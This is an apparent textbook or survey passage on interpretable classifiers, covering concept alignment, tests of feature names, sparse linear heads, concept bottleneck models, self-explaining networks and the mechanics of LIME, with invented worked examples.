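
| | On snow | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Plain crown | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every red-crowned bird scores higher than every plain one, so the ordering constraint holds. The output is still a function of the features, so the constraint on gradients holds too. But with a weight of 10, snow adds one point to the redpoll logit, and that point is counted as part of the contribution of "red crown". A linear head can use this leakage while meeting every constraint.

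### Alignment with a person's concepts

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) propose a condition that excludes this feature. They hold that a feature is interpretable only relative to a particular person's concepts. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow a diagnosis, while a patient can't use it.

The concepts people use to describe an input can differ from the factors that produced it. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people couldn't name. They would call it red, but redness didn't cause its appearance. Theorems showing that the true factors behind the data can be recovered therefore don't guarantee interpretable features, even if their assumptions hold.

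Marconato and colleagues describe the condition as a game of transferring names. Imagine a person with one knob for each of their concepts, who watches the model's features while turning a knob. If the red-crown knob moves a certain feature in a predictable way and no other knob moves it, the person can safely call that feature "red crown". In symbols, each feature φⱼ must have the form

φⱼ = μⱼ(H, Nⱼ)

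where H is a single concept of the person's, Nⱼ is independent random noise and μⱼ is some function. Alignment then has two conditions. As long as H stays fixed, φⱼ must stay unchanged even if someone forcibly changes everything else. And as H increases, the average value of φⱼ must either always rise or always fall.

The feature that responds to snow fails the condition about keeping H fixed, because moving a red-crowned bird onto snow raises the feature's value from 0.8 to 0.9. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned features can't leak if people's concepts can vary independently. Their example of leakage uses white shapes on a black background. A network learns to detect shape and size from images with the object in the centre. If the object then appears near one of two opposite corners, it can be possible to tell which corner from the shape and size features, although neither should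 carry information about position.

A feature must steadily rise or fall with its concept, because a feature can depend on one concept alone and still be useless. If crown redness levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give feature values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, a person who changes the redness can't predict how the feature will change. A feature that steadily falls as the crown gets redder meets the condition, although it violates the ordering constraint of Barbiero and colleagues if it is named "red crown". In practice a reader only needs to know whether the feature rises or falls with the concept.

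Some concepts affect others. Heating metal changes its colour, for example, so changing the temperature should also change the colour feature. To handle such cases, Marconato and colleagues group related concepts into blocks and allow mixing within a block but not between blocks. A model may then encode an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of x and y coordinates. The person must still be able to follow the conversion, and the theory can't determine which conversions people can follow.

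The approach's other demands are fairly modest. Marconato and colleagues require only approximate alignment, and only for the concepts and values that occur in explanations. For example, a classifier of ripe apples needs a colour feature that is right about red, but that feature can be wrong about blue. They also concede that an inattentive or overloaded person can misread an explanation even when its features are perfectly aligned.

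### Testing a feature's name

Nobody can vary every property of a photograph, so researchers rely on more limited tests. These tests can miss a wrong name, such as "red crown" for the earlier detector that responds to any red patch in the upper half of the picture.

One test compares the feature with labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a bird with a red crown, and 18 of the others have red berries near the top. The detector responds to both, so it agrees with the labels on 982 photographs, or 98 per cent. This accuracy mostly reflects how rarely berries appear in the collection, so it isn't strong support for the feature's name. Marconato and colleagues note that accuracy on concept labels also can't reveal leakage. The snow-sensitive feature above would score 100 per cent with a threshold of 0.5.

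The labels can also be wrong, especially if another model supplies them. Barbiero and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies with more and more red, and tested whether three models that handle both images and text could order them by redness. The three disagreed in most cases and deviated significantly from the true order. Two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. The experiment covers only one concept on a very simple image, but redness is an easy concept. Moondream2's internal representation did contain the correct order, since using it to match each image to the nearest of a set of reference images recovered the order perfectly. A feature trained on the model's answers would still have learned the wrong order.

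Another common test is to look at the inputs on which a feature has its highest values and name the feature after what those inputs share. The detector's top 20 photographs might all show redpolls at close range, with large red crowns. Berries might produce a value of only 0.6, too low to reach the top 20, but with a weight of 2, that value would still add 1.2 points to the redpoll logit.

The top examples may also share several properties. Marconato and colleagues raise this problem for heatmaps. If a heatmap highlights a red sports car, the classifier could be responding to the car, its red color or its sportiness. A feature whose top examples were twenty pictures of red sports cars would be just as ambiguous. Lipton notes that researchers have also questioned using each topic's top words to interpret topic models, which sort documents by theme.

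A stronger test is to change the input. When we recolour the red crown brown in the photograph, the feature drops, and when we paint a plain crown red, it rises again. Both results fit the name "red crown", but they also fit "red patch in the upper half". To tell the two apart, we have to leave the crown alone and add red berries in the upper half. In general, changing the named property can show that a feature responds to it, but to show that the feature responds to nothing else, we have to change other things too.

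Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring these two properties separately. The interventional robustness score estimates how far a feature moves when other factors change. A rank correlation measures whether larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the features. They prefer this to linear DCI, an older measure that uses a sparse linear model to predict each concept from the features and tests whether each feature helps to predict only one concept. Linear DCI would give a lower score to a feature equal to the square of redness, although that feature rises whenever redness does.

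Even good interventions test only what someone thought to vary. In the white-shapes example, the features could pass every test with the object in the centre and still leak its position when it is near a corner. Marconato and colleagues also found no measure suited to concepts that influence each other.

### Readable phrases over unreadable coordinates

For text, there is a way to get readable units without making the entries of φ readable. Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, split a text into words and short phrases and pass each one separately through BERT, a language model, to get a list of numbers. They add up these lists and train a linear head on the total. If e(p) is the list for phrase p, then φ(x) is the sum of the lists for all phrases in the text, and the score is

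w·φ(x) + b = w·e(p₁) + w·e(p₂) + … + b

The contribution of a phrase is w·e(p), a single number. In this invented example, each cell is a coordinate's weight times its value for that phrase:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Phrase total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not very" | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| "funny" | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate total | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The bottom row is the usual explanation by features, but readers can't interpret it because the coordinates have no names. The right-hand column adds up to the same score and is easy to read. After training, we can store the phrase totals in a dictionary and discard BERT, which leaves an ordinary linear model whose features are the phrases in the text and whose weights are their totals.

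These features' names hardly need testing, since anyone can check whether a review contains the words "not very". Singh and Gao instead checked whether the weights make sense. In a model trained on film reviews, "not very" had a strongly negative weight and "without resorting" a strongly positive one. The weights also had a strong positive correlation with sentiment scores people had given to individual phrases, which the model hadn't seen in training.

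BERT is useful here because there are too many phrases to learn a separate weight for each. One of the film-review datasets contains 147,426 different three-word phrases, and 93 per cent of them occur only once. Emb-GAM learns only one weight per embedding coordinate, and it can score phrases that never occurred in training. It was 81.6 per cent accurate on this dataset, against 75.0 per cent for a linear model that learned a weight for each phrase. BERT fine-tuned for the task reached 87.5 per cent, and it beat Emb-GAM by 4 to 6 points on all four datasets that Singh and Gao tried. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, because Emb-GAM is a separate classifier and not an explanation of BERT.

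Part of the accuracy comes from longer phrases, which Singh and Gao say make the model less interpretable. With single words only, accuracy on the same film reviews fell to 76.8 per cent. If the model uses one-word and two-word phrases, "not very funny" has five contributions, three from single words and two from pairs of adjacent words. Deleting "not" removes two of them, which is the same difficulty as with the product term in exclusive-or. A 20-word review has 39 contributions, which are easy to understand individually but too many to take in together.

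The dictionary also doesn't explain how a phrase got its weight, which still depends on coordinates that nobody can interpret and on what BERT had learned. When Singh and Gao used BERT without fine-tuning, accuracy at recognising emotions in tweets fell from 89.5 to 67.1 per cent.

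## The linear part: how many features it uses and whether its weights may change

A linear head that adds up 2,048 features is hard to interpret even if each feature is readable. The usual remedy is a sparse head, in which most weights are exactly zero. Sparsity tends to lower accuracy somewhat, and some researchers try to recover the loss by letting the weights change from one input to the next.

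### Fitting a sparse head

Wong and colleagues fit sparse heads with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics that adds a penalty for large weights to the error. For a single score with target y, it chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/2N) Σ (w·φ(x) + b − y)² + λ × (α Σ|wⱼ| + (1 − α) × ½ Σwⱼ²)

The first term is half the average squared error over N examples. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute and the squared weights. For a classifier, cross-entropy replaces the squared error. It penalises a low probability for the right class.

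The two penalties have different effects. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We can then solve for each weight separately. If c is the weight that minimises the error alone, the elastic net gives

w = sign(c) × max(|c| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

The absolute penalty subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes 0. The squared penalty divides every weight by the same number, so none reaches 0. With λ = 0.5, weights of 2 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0 under the absolute penalty alone, and about 1.33 and 0.2 under the squared penalty alone.

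The squared penalty also determines how weight is divided between features that always have the same value, such as the red crown and pink breast in the earlier example. Weights of 2 and 0 have the same absolute penalty as weights of 1 and 1 but twice the squared penalty, so the elastic net splits the weight evenly. This makes the weights unique, but only by convention, since any split with the same total gives the same predictions.

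A solver produces a range of heads, from sparse to dense, by starting with a λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowering it in steps and refitting the head each time. The features that reduce the error most tend to get nonzero weights first. This series of heads is called the regularisation path, and a user can choose any head from it after checking accuracy on held-out data. Wong and colleagues say that existing solvers struggled to fit a head for even one λ on problems the size of ImageNet. Their solver computes a whole path in hours on a single graphics processor.

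### How much accuracy a sparse head keeps

Wong and colleagues froze each network's features and refitted only its last layer. From each path they took the sparsest head whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5 per cent of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features were enough for each class. They then tested each head with only its largest weights (ten for photographs, five for text) and again with only the remaining weights. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

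| Task | Head | All weights | Largest only | Remaining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Ten kinds of place | Dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film reviews | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Insulting comments | Dense | 72.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Sparse | 77.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

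Listing the largest weights of a dense head can mislead readers, because the classifier may barely need those features. In the film review task, the top five features alone do little better than chance, and removing them barely lowers accuracy. In the task with ten kinds of place, the top ten features of the dense head are enough by themselves, but the remaining features together are also enough.

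These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the original classifier. A sparse head is a new classifier on the old features, so it explains the original only to the extent that their outputs agree.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a head's output. They showed untrained annotators pictures illustrating five randomly chosen features that a head used for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights. The annotators then chose which of three photographs best matched the class, and an answer counted as correct if the classifier gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over 1,000 tasks, annotators were right 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse head and 35.6 per cent with the dense one, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Some of this gap arises because five features are a good part of a sparse head's list for a class but a tiny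 part of the dense head's 2,048, so annotators saw more of the sparse head, which is also the practical argument for sparsity.

A shorter list of features can also help people find faults. Other researchers had trained a model to detect toxic comments without treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. When Wong and colleagues gave it a sparse head, words about identity made up 43 per cent of the word clouds for the features that counted against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the threshold for toxicity. Strictly, this shows a fault in the network with the sparse head, though its features came from the original network.

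### Why a dense head makes the names irrelevant

ResNet-50's features have no names that could misdescribe them. When features are named, a dense head causes a worse problem than a long explanation.

Let h be the n numbers in a network's hidden layer, and let each of K named features be a weighted sum of them, so that φ = Ah. Suppose K is at least n and A has full column rank, which means that two different values of h never give the same φ. Then the matrix A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ recovers h from φ, because A⁺A is the identity. For any linear head on h, with weights V,

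Vh + b = VA⁺Ah + b = (VA⁺)φ + b

A head on φ with weights W = VA⁺ therefore gives exactly the same scores as the head on h, whatever the features are called.

For example, let h have two entries and let the score be 3h₁ + h₂. Define "red crown" as h₁ + h₂ and "long beak" as h₁ − h₂. The score is then 2 × red crown + long beak, and it would be the same if we had given the two features names unrelated to birds.

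*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "linearity problem" and points out that many recent concept bottleneck models have it, because they compute their named features linearly from a pretrained network and then add a linear head. The paper describes the named features in such models as mathematically redundant, but that is too strong when there are fewer features than hidden numbers, since the head can then use only part of h.

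Experiments with meaningless names show the problem clearly. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors with the same number of entries. Each feature's value was the similarity between the image's vector and a phrase's vector, which is linear in the image's vector once that vector has been scaled to length 1. They trained a linear head on these features to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB, a standard collection of photographs.

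With 512 features, random combinations of one to five English words worked as well as descriptions of birds written by the language model GPT-3. Accuracy fell only slightly with 256 random phrases, but sharply with 64. Yan and colleagues suggest that the lists for random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so that together they preserve the whole image list. Similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", did worse than random words when there were many of them and better when there were few. So the names started to matter once there were too few features to preserve the whole image list.

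Tapli and colleagues got more than 85 per cent accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes using strings such as "hboxpfschan", and again using terms from Roman law. They recommend that anyone who builds such a model also try it with irrelevant features.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a version for untrained features, where every entry of A is a random number. For any linear score with weights w on h, the best head on K random features has an average squared error of at most

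λmax × (1 − K/n) × ‖w‖² for K below n, and 0 from n upwards

where λmax is the largest variance of h in any direction. If h varies equally in all directions, this means that 256 random features out of 512 dimensions capture half the variance of any score on average. The predicted class can survive better than the scores do, because it only has to stay ahead of the others, which may be why Yan and colleagues lost so little at 256.

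Researchers have proposed structural fixes. Tapli and colleagues insert a layer that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) into the step that computes the features, and they report that the choice of features then affects accuracy. But a network with enough units can still compute any linear map, because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0), so this layer doesn't rule out the old behaviour. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) divides the decision among the nodes of a tree, each with its own features. With m nodes, it would take on the order of m × n random features to keep the classes separable, compared with n for a single layer. That makes meaningless features harder to use, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining ones match their names.

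### Counting the features behind a prediction

A sparse head prevents the construction W = VA⁺, which normally needs nearly all the weights. To compare models fairly, Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to fix the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero entries in W) / (number of classes)

NEC counts the weights for a class, whether or not they matter to a given photograph. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) objects that capping NEC limits the vocabulary too much when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 features in the whole model. A class such as "pineapple" may need many features to cover both peeled fruit and fruit in a field, even though each photograph involves only a few of them.

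Their alternative is the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they find the smallest number of features whose absolute contributions add up to at least a fraction τ of the total absolute contribution. The NCC is the average of this number over images and classes.

The table below uses the redpoll photo from the first section, with the sparrow row's weight for webbed feet set to 0. Each cell shows the contribution, with the weight in brackets.

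| Class | Red crown | Long beak | Webbed feet | Non-zero weights | Needed for τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redpoll | 2 (2) | −0.2 (−1) | 0 (−3) | 3 | 2 |
| Sparrow | −1 (−1) | −0.2 (−1) | 0 (0) | 2 | 2 |

The NEC is 2.5 and the NCC for this photo is 2. The contributions for the redpoll total 2.2, and 95 per cent of that is 2.09, so the crown's 2 points alone are not quite enough. With τ = 0.9, the crown alone would be enough for the redpoll, and the NCC would be 1.5.

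Unlike NEC, NCC has the weakness of depending on where each feature's zero lies. If we add 1 to every value of a feature and adjust the constant b to compensate, the contributions change but the scores don't. De Santis, Tong and colleagues standardise their features, so a feature contributes nothing at its average value, and an absent feature can contribute, for example as "NOT red crown".

Limiting the number of features during fitting is very different from hiding most of them afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues took three earlier kinds of concept bottleneck model trained on CUB and kept only the five largest weights for each class, which changed between 49 and 98 per cent of the predictions. In their own model, fitted to an NEC of 5, the same step changed only 0.12 per cent, as expected with so few weights left to remove. An explanation that lists only the top five features of a dense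 head may therefore have very low fidelity to it.

### Sparsity does not guarantee meaning

Srivastava and colleagues hoped that a small NEC would also expose meaningless features. With features from a version of CLIP and an NEC of 5, an untrained layer classified 25 per cent of the CUB birds correctly, and their trained layer 60 per cent. On ImageNet the figures were 18 and 60 per cent. These results support the idea, but it failed on the birds when they used an ordinary image network, ResNet-18, instead. With an NEC of 5, the untrained layer reached 69 per cent, compared with 76 for their trained layer and 54 for LF-CBM, an earlier method that trains its features to imitate CLIP. That network's hidden layer probably already separated the species so well that a few random directions were enough to tell them apart.

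Labels can also leak the class into the features. To save work, Srivastava and colleagues ran an object detector for each feature only on photographs of the classes it was supposed to describe. If "red crown" can be positive only in photographs of redpolls, a network that learns the feature has more or less learned to detect redpolls. De Santis, Tong and colleagues replaced the real feature names with random words in this set-up. On CUB, the model came close to the accuracy of the original black-box network with an NCC of only about 1.5, which means that one or two meaningless features per prediction were enough.

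When De Santis, Tong and colleagues labelled every feature on photographs of all classes, accuracy fell with both real and random names, and real names did slightly better when the NCC was low. Their own model takes its features from directions in a trained network's hidden layer and uses a language model to name and label them. With an NCC of 5, it was 73.7 per cent accurate on CUB and 72.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 76.7 and 76.2 per cent for the black-box networks. It beat the version with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from about 10 upwards. They concede that controlling the NCC doesn't eliminate leakage.

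A direct test needs to compare the active features with what is in the photograph. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, did this with CUB, where people have marked which of 312 attributes each bird shows, and with SUN, a collection of scenes with 102 attributes. They measured three things for each model:

- Sparsity is the share of features that are inactive on an image.
- Precision is the share of active features that people had marked as present.
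- Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three (3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a low value on any one of them greatly lowers it.

Two of their CUB models used the same image network and method of choosing active features, but one took its features from a predictor trained on the human labels and the other from CLIP's similarity scores.

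| Features from | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| CLIP scores | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |

The two are nearly equal in accuracy and sparsity. But in the CLIP model, about 14 of the 312 attributes are active per photograph, and on average only two or three of those are actually present. Panousis and Marcos's two example birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. If that is typical, choosing attributes at random would give a precision of 9 or 10 per cent, and the CLIP model does only about twice as well. The most accurate related model classified 83.2 per cent of the birds correctly, with a precision of 15.3 per cent.

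Researchers often check features by binary accuracy, which counts correct absences as well as correct presences. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so this measure hides almost all of the difference between the model trained on human labels, which scores 90.2 per cent, and the CLIP model, which scores 87.1 per cent.

Low precision can result from the test setup rather than the method. Panousis and Marcos also tested models designed for large, automatically generated vocabularies, and acknowledge that restricting those models to the 312 attributes may have put them at a disadvantage. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had the highest precision in that comparison, 0.65, but an accuracy of only 61.7 per cent.

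They also asked 50 people to look at the active features for 30 images and rate how sure they were that the model had classified each image correctly. A model's average rating correlated at 0.97 with its clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. The reported p-values imply that only eight models entered these correlations, so the small difference between the clarity and precision correlations means little. The ratings also measure people's trust in the model, not their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

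### Weights that depend on the input

The sparse models of Panousis and Marcos use a learned function of the whole image to decide which features are active for each photograph. A feature with a weight of 2 may therefore have an effective weight of 0 on the next photograph. The choice of active features can itself depend on the species, which gives the model a second way to pass on information.

Self-explaining neural networks go further. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from a linear model and let a neural network compute a new set of weights for every input:

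f(x) = θ(x)·φ(x) = θ₁(x)φ₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)φₖ(x)

For any single input, this still gives a list of features, weights and contributions. The toy redpoll score, 2 × crown × (1 − feet), fits this form exactly, with a weight of 2 × (1 − feet) on the crown and 0 on the feet.

The features should meet three criteria. They should preserve the relevant information about the input, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call fidelity, though it is closer to sufficiency. An input should need only a few features, with little overlap between them. Each feature should also have an immediate meaning for a person. To work toward these criteria, they train a second network to rebuild the input from the features, encourage sparse feature values, and illustrate each feature with the training examples on which it is highest. In a model of handwritten digits, the examples for one feature seemed to share a diagonal stroke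 of a kind found mostly in 7s. Such examples can be misread in the same ways as any other list of top inputs.

The weights need a restriction too, because without one the formula excludes nothing. Let the first feature be the constant 1, with f(x) itself as its weight, and set all other weights to 0. The result reproduces any classifier perfectly:

f(x) = f(x) × 1

The explanation for the redpoll photo would be a feature with a value of 1, a weight of 1.3 and a contribution of 1.3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that a model with unrestricted weights is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

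They therefore require the weights to be stable, meaning that near any input x₀ there is some number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L × ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖

The weights may change only if the features do, and at a limited rate. If the constant is the only feature, its weight can't change, so the condition excludes this degenerate case unless f is constant near x₀. But the condition compares the change in the whole list of weights with the change in the whole list of features, so if the model has other features that vary, the constant's weight may vary with them, even if their own weights are 0.

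Since this condition is hard to enforce directly, training uses a penalty instead:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and J is the table of derivatives of the features. The second term is the gradient that f would have if the weights were fixed at their current values. By the product rule, subtracting it from ∇f leaves the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights. In the degenerate case the second term is zero, because the constant feature has zero gradient and the other features have zero weight. The penalty then equals the whole gradient of f, even if the other features vary. A setting λ determines how much accuracy training may give up to reduce the penalty.

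Even so, contributions no longer show how changing a feature would affect the score. For example, a bird with a red crown and webbed feet has a toy score of 0. With the weights above, crown and feet both contribute 0, although removing the feet would raise the score to 2. The same score can be written with a weight of 2 on the crown and −2 × crown on the feet, which makes the contributions 2 and −2. Both versions give the exact score for every bird. If we treat crown and feet as the inputs, the penalty at this bird is 2 for either version, so it does not favor the more informative one.

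### Weights computed from concept embeddings

*Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025; the first author is a different De Santis) applies variable weights to named features. It builds on concept embedding models, which represent each named feature by a list of numbers instead of a single number. This makes the model more flexible, but a linear head over those lists is unreadable because their entries have no names.

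Their model, LICEM, uses the lists only to compute weights. A small network turns the list eⱼ of feature j into a weight for each class, and another turns all the lists together into a constant. The score for class i is then a sum over ordinary feature values cⱼ between 0 and 1:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(eⱼ) × cⱼ + bᵢ(e)

Training penalises the absolute size of the weights, which keeps the number of features in each sum small. It also penalises the squared size of the constant, because the model could otherwise easily put its answer there instead of in the weighted features.

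In their main example, De Santis, Bich and colleagues consider a patient's review saying that a drug works and that its side effects are also common with most other medications. A concept bottleneck model with one fixed weight for "side effects" classifies the review as negative. LICEM gives "side effects" a low weight in this review and "effective" a high one, and classifies it as positive. Across their experiments, they report that LICEM is more accurate than concept bottleneck models with a linear head and matches or exceeds the accuracy of uninterpretable models. They also found that it responds better to interventions than existing methods do, and that it was more interpretable than two other embedding-based models in a user study.

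In the drug example, the explanation shows that side effects counted for little in the first review but not why, because the reason is in the embedding. Suppose another patient reports the same benefit, but with side effects that no other drug causes. Both reviews can have the same values for "effective" and "side effects" but receive opposite verdicts, so the named features don't determine the verdict. A model with fixed weights could have handled both reviews if it had a further feature, "side effects no worse than usual".

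LICEM's training objective also has no stability penalty. Any feature whose value is close to 1 can play the role of the constant feature in the degenerate case, as long as its embedding carries enough information about the answer. Embeddings in concept embedding models carry such information. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained linear models to predict a bird's species from a concept embedding model's embeddings and, separately, from its feature values. Accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with the embeddings in one setting and 16 points higher in another. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that concept embedding models may even be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks for this reason. Neither paper measures how much of that information LICEM's weights use. One could test this by holding the feature values fixed,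 swapping in embeddings from other reviews, and counting how often the verdict changes.

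## Fitting a linear model to a classifier from outside

The sparse and input-dependent models described above either use features from inside a network or require training a new one. LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input, so it works on any classifier.

### The algorithm

To explain one photograph, LIME does the following:

1. It divides the photograph into parts, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
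2. It makes altered copies by switching off parts at random, and describes each copy by a list z′ with a 1 for every part that is on and a 0 for every part that is off.
3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model g that predicts the recorded probabilities from the lists and uses at most K parts.

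For text, the parts are words, and LIME switches a word off by deleting it. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and π(z) = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original, and ν controls how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The loss L measures infidelity, or how much g disagrees with the classifier on nearby copies. The penalty Ω measures complexity. For linear models it is 0 if at most K weights are non-zero and infinite otherwise. Searching every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME picks K parts with the lasso (the elastic net with only its absolute-value penalty) and then refits their weights by least squares.

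Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction made by a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction made by Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes.

### An example with three parts

Suppose a photograph of a redpoll has three parts: the crown, the breast and the snow behind the bird. Only eight copies are possible, so we can use all of them. The classifier's outputs below are invented. The closeness weights follow the formula in LIME's standard software, where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of parts that are on, and ν is 0.25.

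| Crown | Breast | Snow | Classifier | Closeness | Fit with equal weights | Fit with closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
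| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0 | −0.10 |

If all eight copies count equally, the best linear model is

0.5 × crown + 0.25 × breast + 0.1 × snow

with a constant of 0. Its R² is 0.96. With the closeness weights, the three coefficients become 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12, and the constant becomes −0.10. This version is almost exact for the unaltered photograph, but it gives the blank copy a probability below zero. That copy has so little weight that the error costs almost nothing.

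If K is 2 and the weights are equal, LIME drops the snow and keeps the other two coefficients, and the constant rises to 0.05. The explanation is shorter, but it gives 0.8 for the unaltered photograph, where the classifier gives 0.9.

### The map runs the other way

LIME's map goes in the opposite direction to φ. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as a function h that turns an on/off list into an input, so that LIME fits

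g(z′) ≈ f(h(z′))

The linear model therefore approximates the classifier on altered inputs. It doesn't factor f into two steps, and the classifier may have no internal part that corresponds to "crown on". Even if g matched all eight rows of the table exactly, we would only know what the classifier outputs for those eight pictures.

Each photograph has its own h. The first entry of the list represents the bird's crown in this photograph but might represent a patch of sky in another, so we can't apply g to a photograph of a second bird. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask g to match the classifier only near the input being explained.

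For images and text, this arrangement removes one source of error. Each list produces exactly one altered input, so two copies with the same features can't have different scores. The features are therefore always sufficient, in the sense used earlier, and all the remaining error comes from non-linearity. That error can still be large, as it was for the LIME surrogates of Re Depaolini and Hasson. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

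Someone also has to decide what "off" means. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to replace the pixels in a part of the image rather than remove them.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different coefficients. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. It studies the software's default settings, which switch each part off with a probability of one half, fill switched-off parts with their average colour, and use 1,000 copies and no limit K.

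The proof doesn't show that 1,000 copies are enough. The number it requires grows with d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of parts. With the default ν of 0.25, the second factor alone is more than 10²⁷.

The limit has a simple form when ν is very large, so that all copies count equally:

coefficient of part j = 2 × (average of f when part j is on − average of f over all copies)

In the table, the classifier's average is 0.675 when the crown is on and 0.425 overall, which gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, as before. This equals the average with the crown on minus the average with it off.

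Garreau and Mardaoui also show that the explanation is linear in the model. If a classifier's score is the sum of two functions, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. The reason is visible in the formula for weighted least squares:

coefficients = (ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ZᵀΠy

The rows of Z are the on/off lists (each with an extra 1 for the constant), Π holds the closeness weights, and y holds the classifier's outputs. Only y depends on the classifier, and the formula multiplies it by a fixed matrix.

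LIME's explanation of a logit combines its explanations of the features using the same weights as the network's linear head. If a logit is 2 × feature A − feature B, its LIME explanation is twice the explanation of A minus the explanation of B. This rule doesn't hold for probabilities, which aren't sums of contributions. It also fails when LIME selects K parts, because which parts it selects depends on y.

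Garreau and Mardaoui then test LIME on classifiers simple enough that the right explanation is known. One is a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one part, that part gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape is spread over p parts and ν is large, each of those parts gets about 1/2^(p−1), even one that contains only a small piece of the shape. When they run LIME on a handwritten digit, the results match these predictions.

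The linear model has positive coefficients on the right parts, but it fits worse as the division gets finer, even though the detector stays the same. With the shape in four parts and equal weights, each coefficient is 0.125. The linear model gives the unaltered image a score of about 0.31, while the detector outputs 1, and the linear model's R² is about 0.27.

For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, the coefficient of a part is

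Σ (pixel weight) × (pixel value − fill value)

summed over the pixels in that part. With a black fill (value 0), this is the part's total contribution in the sense used throughout. With the default fill, it can be badly misleading. Suppose a classifier measures how red the crown is by adding up the redness of its pixels with equal weights. Painting the crown in its average colour leaves the total unchanged, so LIME gives the crown a coefficient of 0, although it is the only thing the classifier uses.

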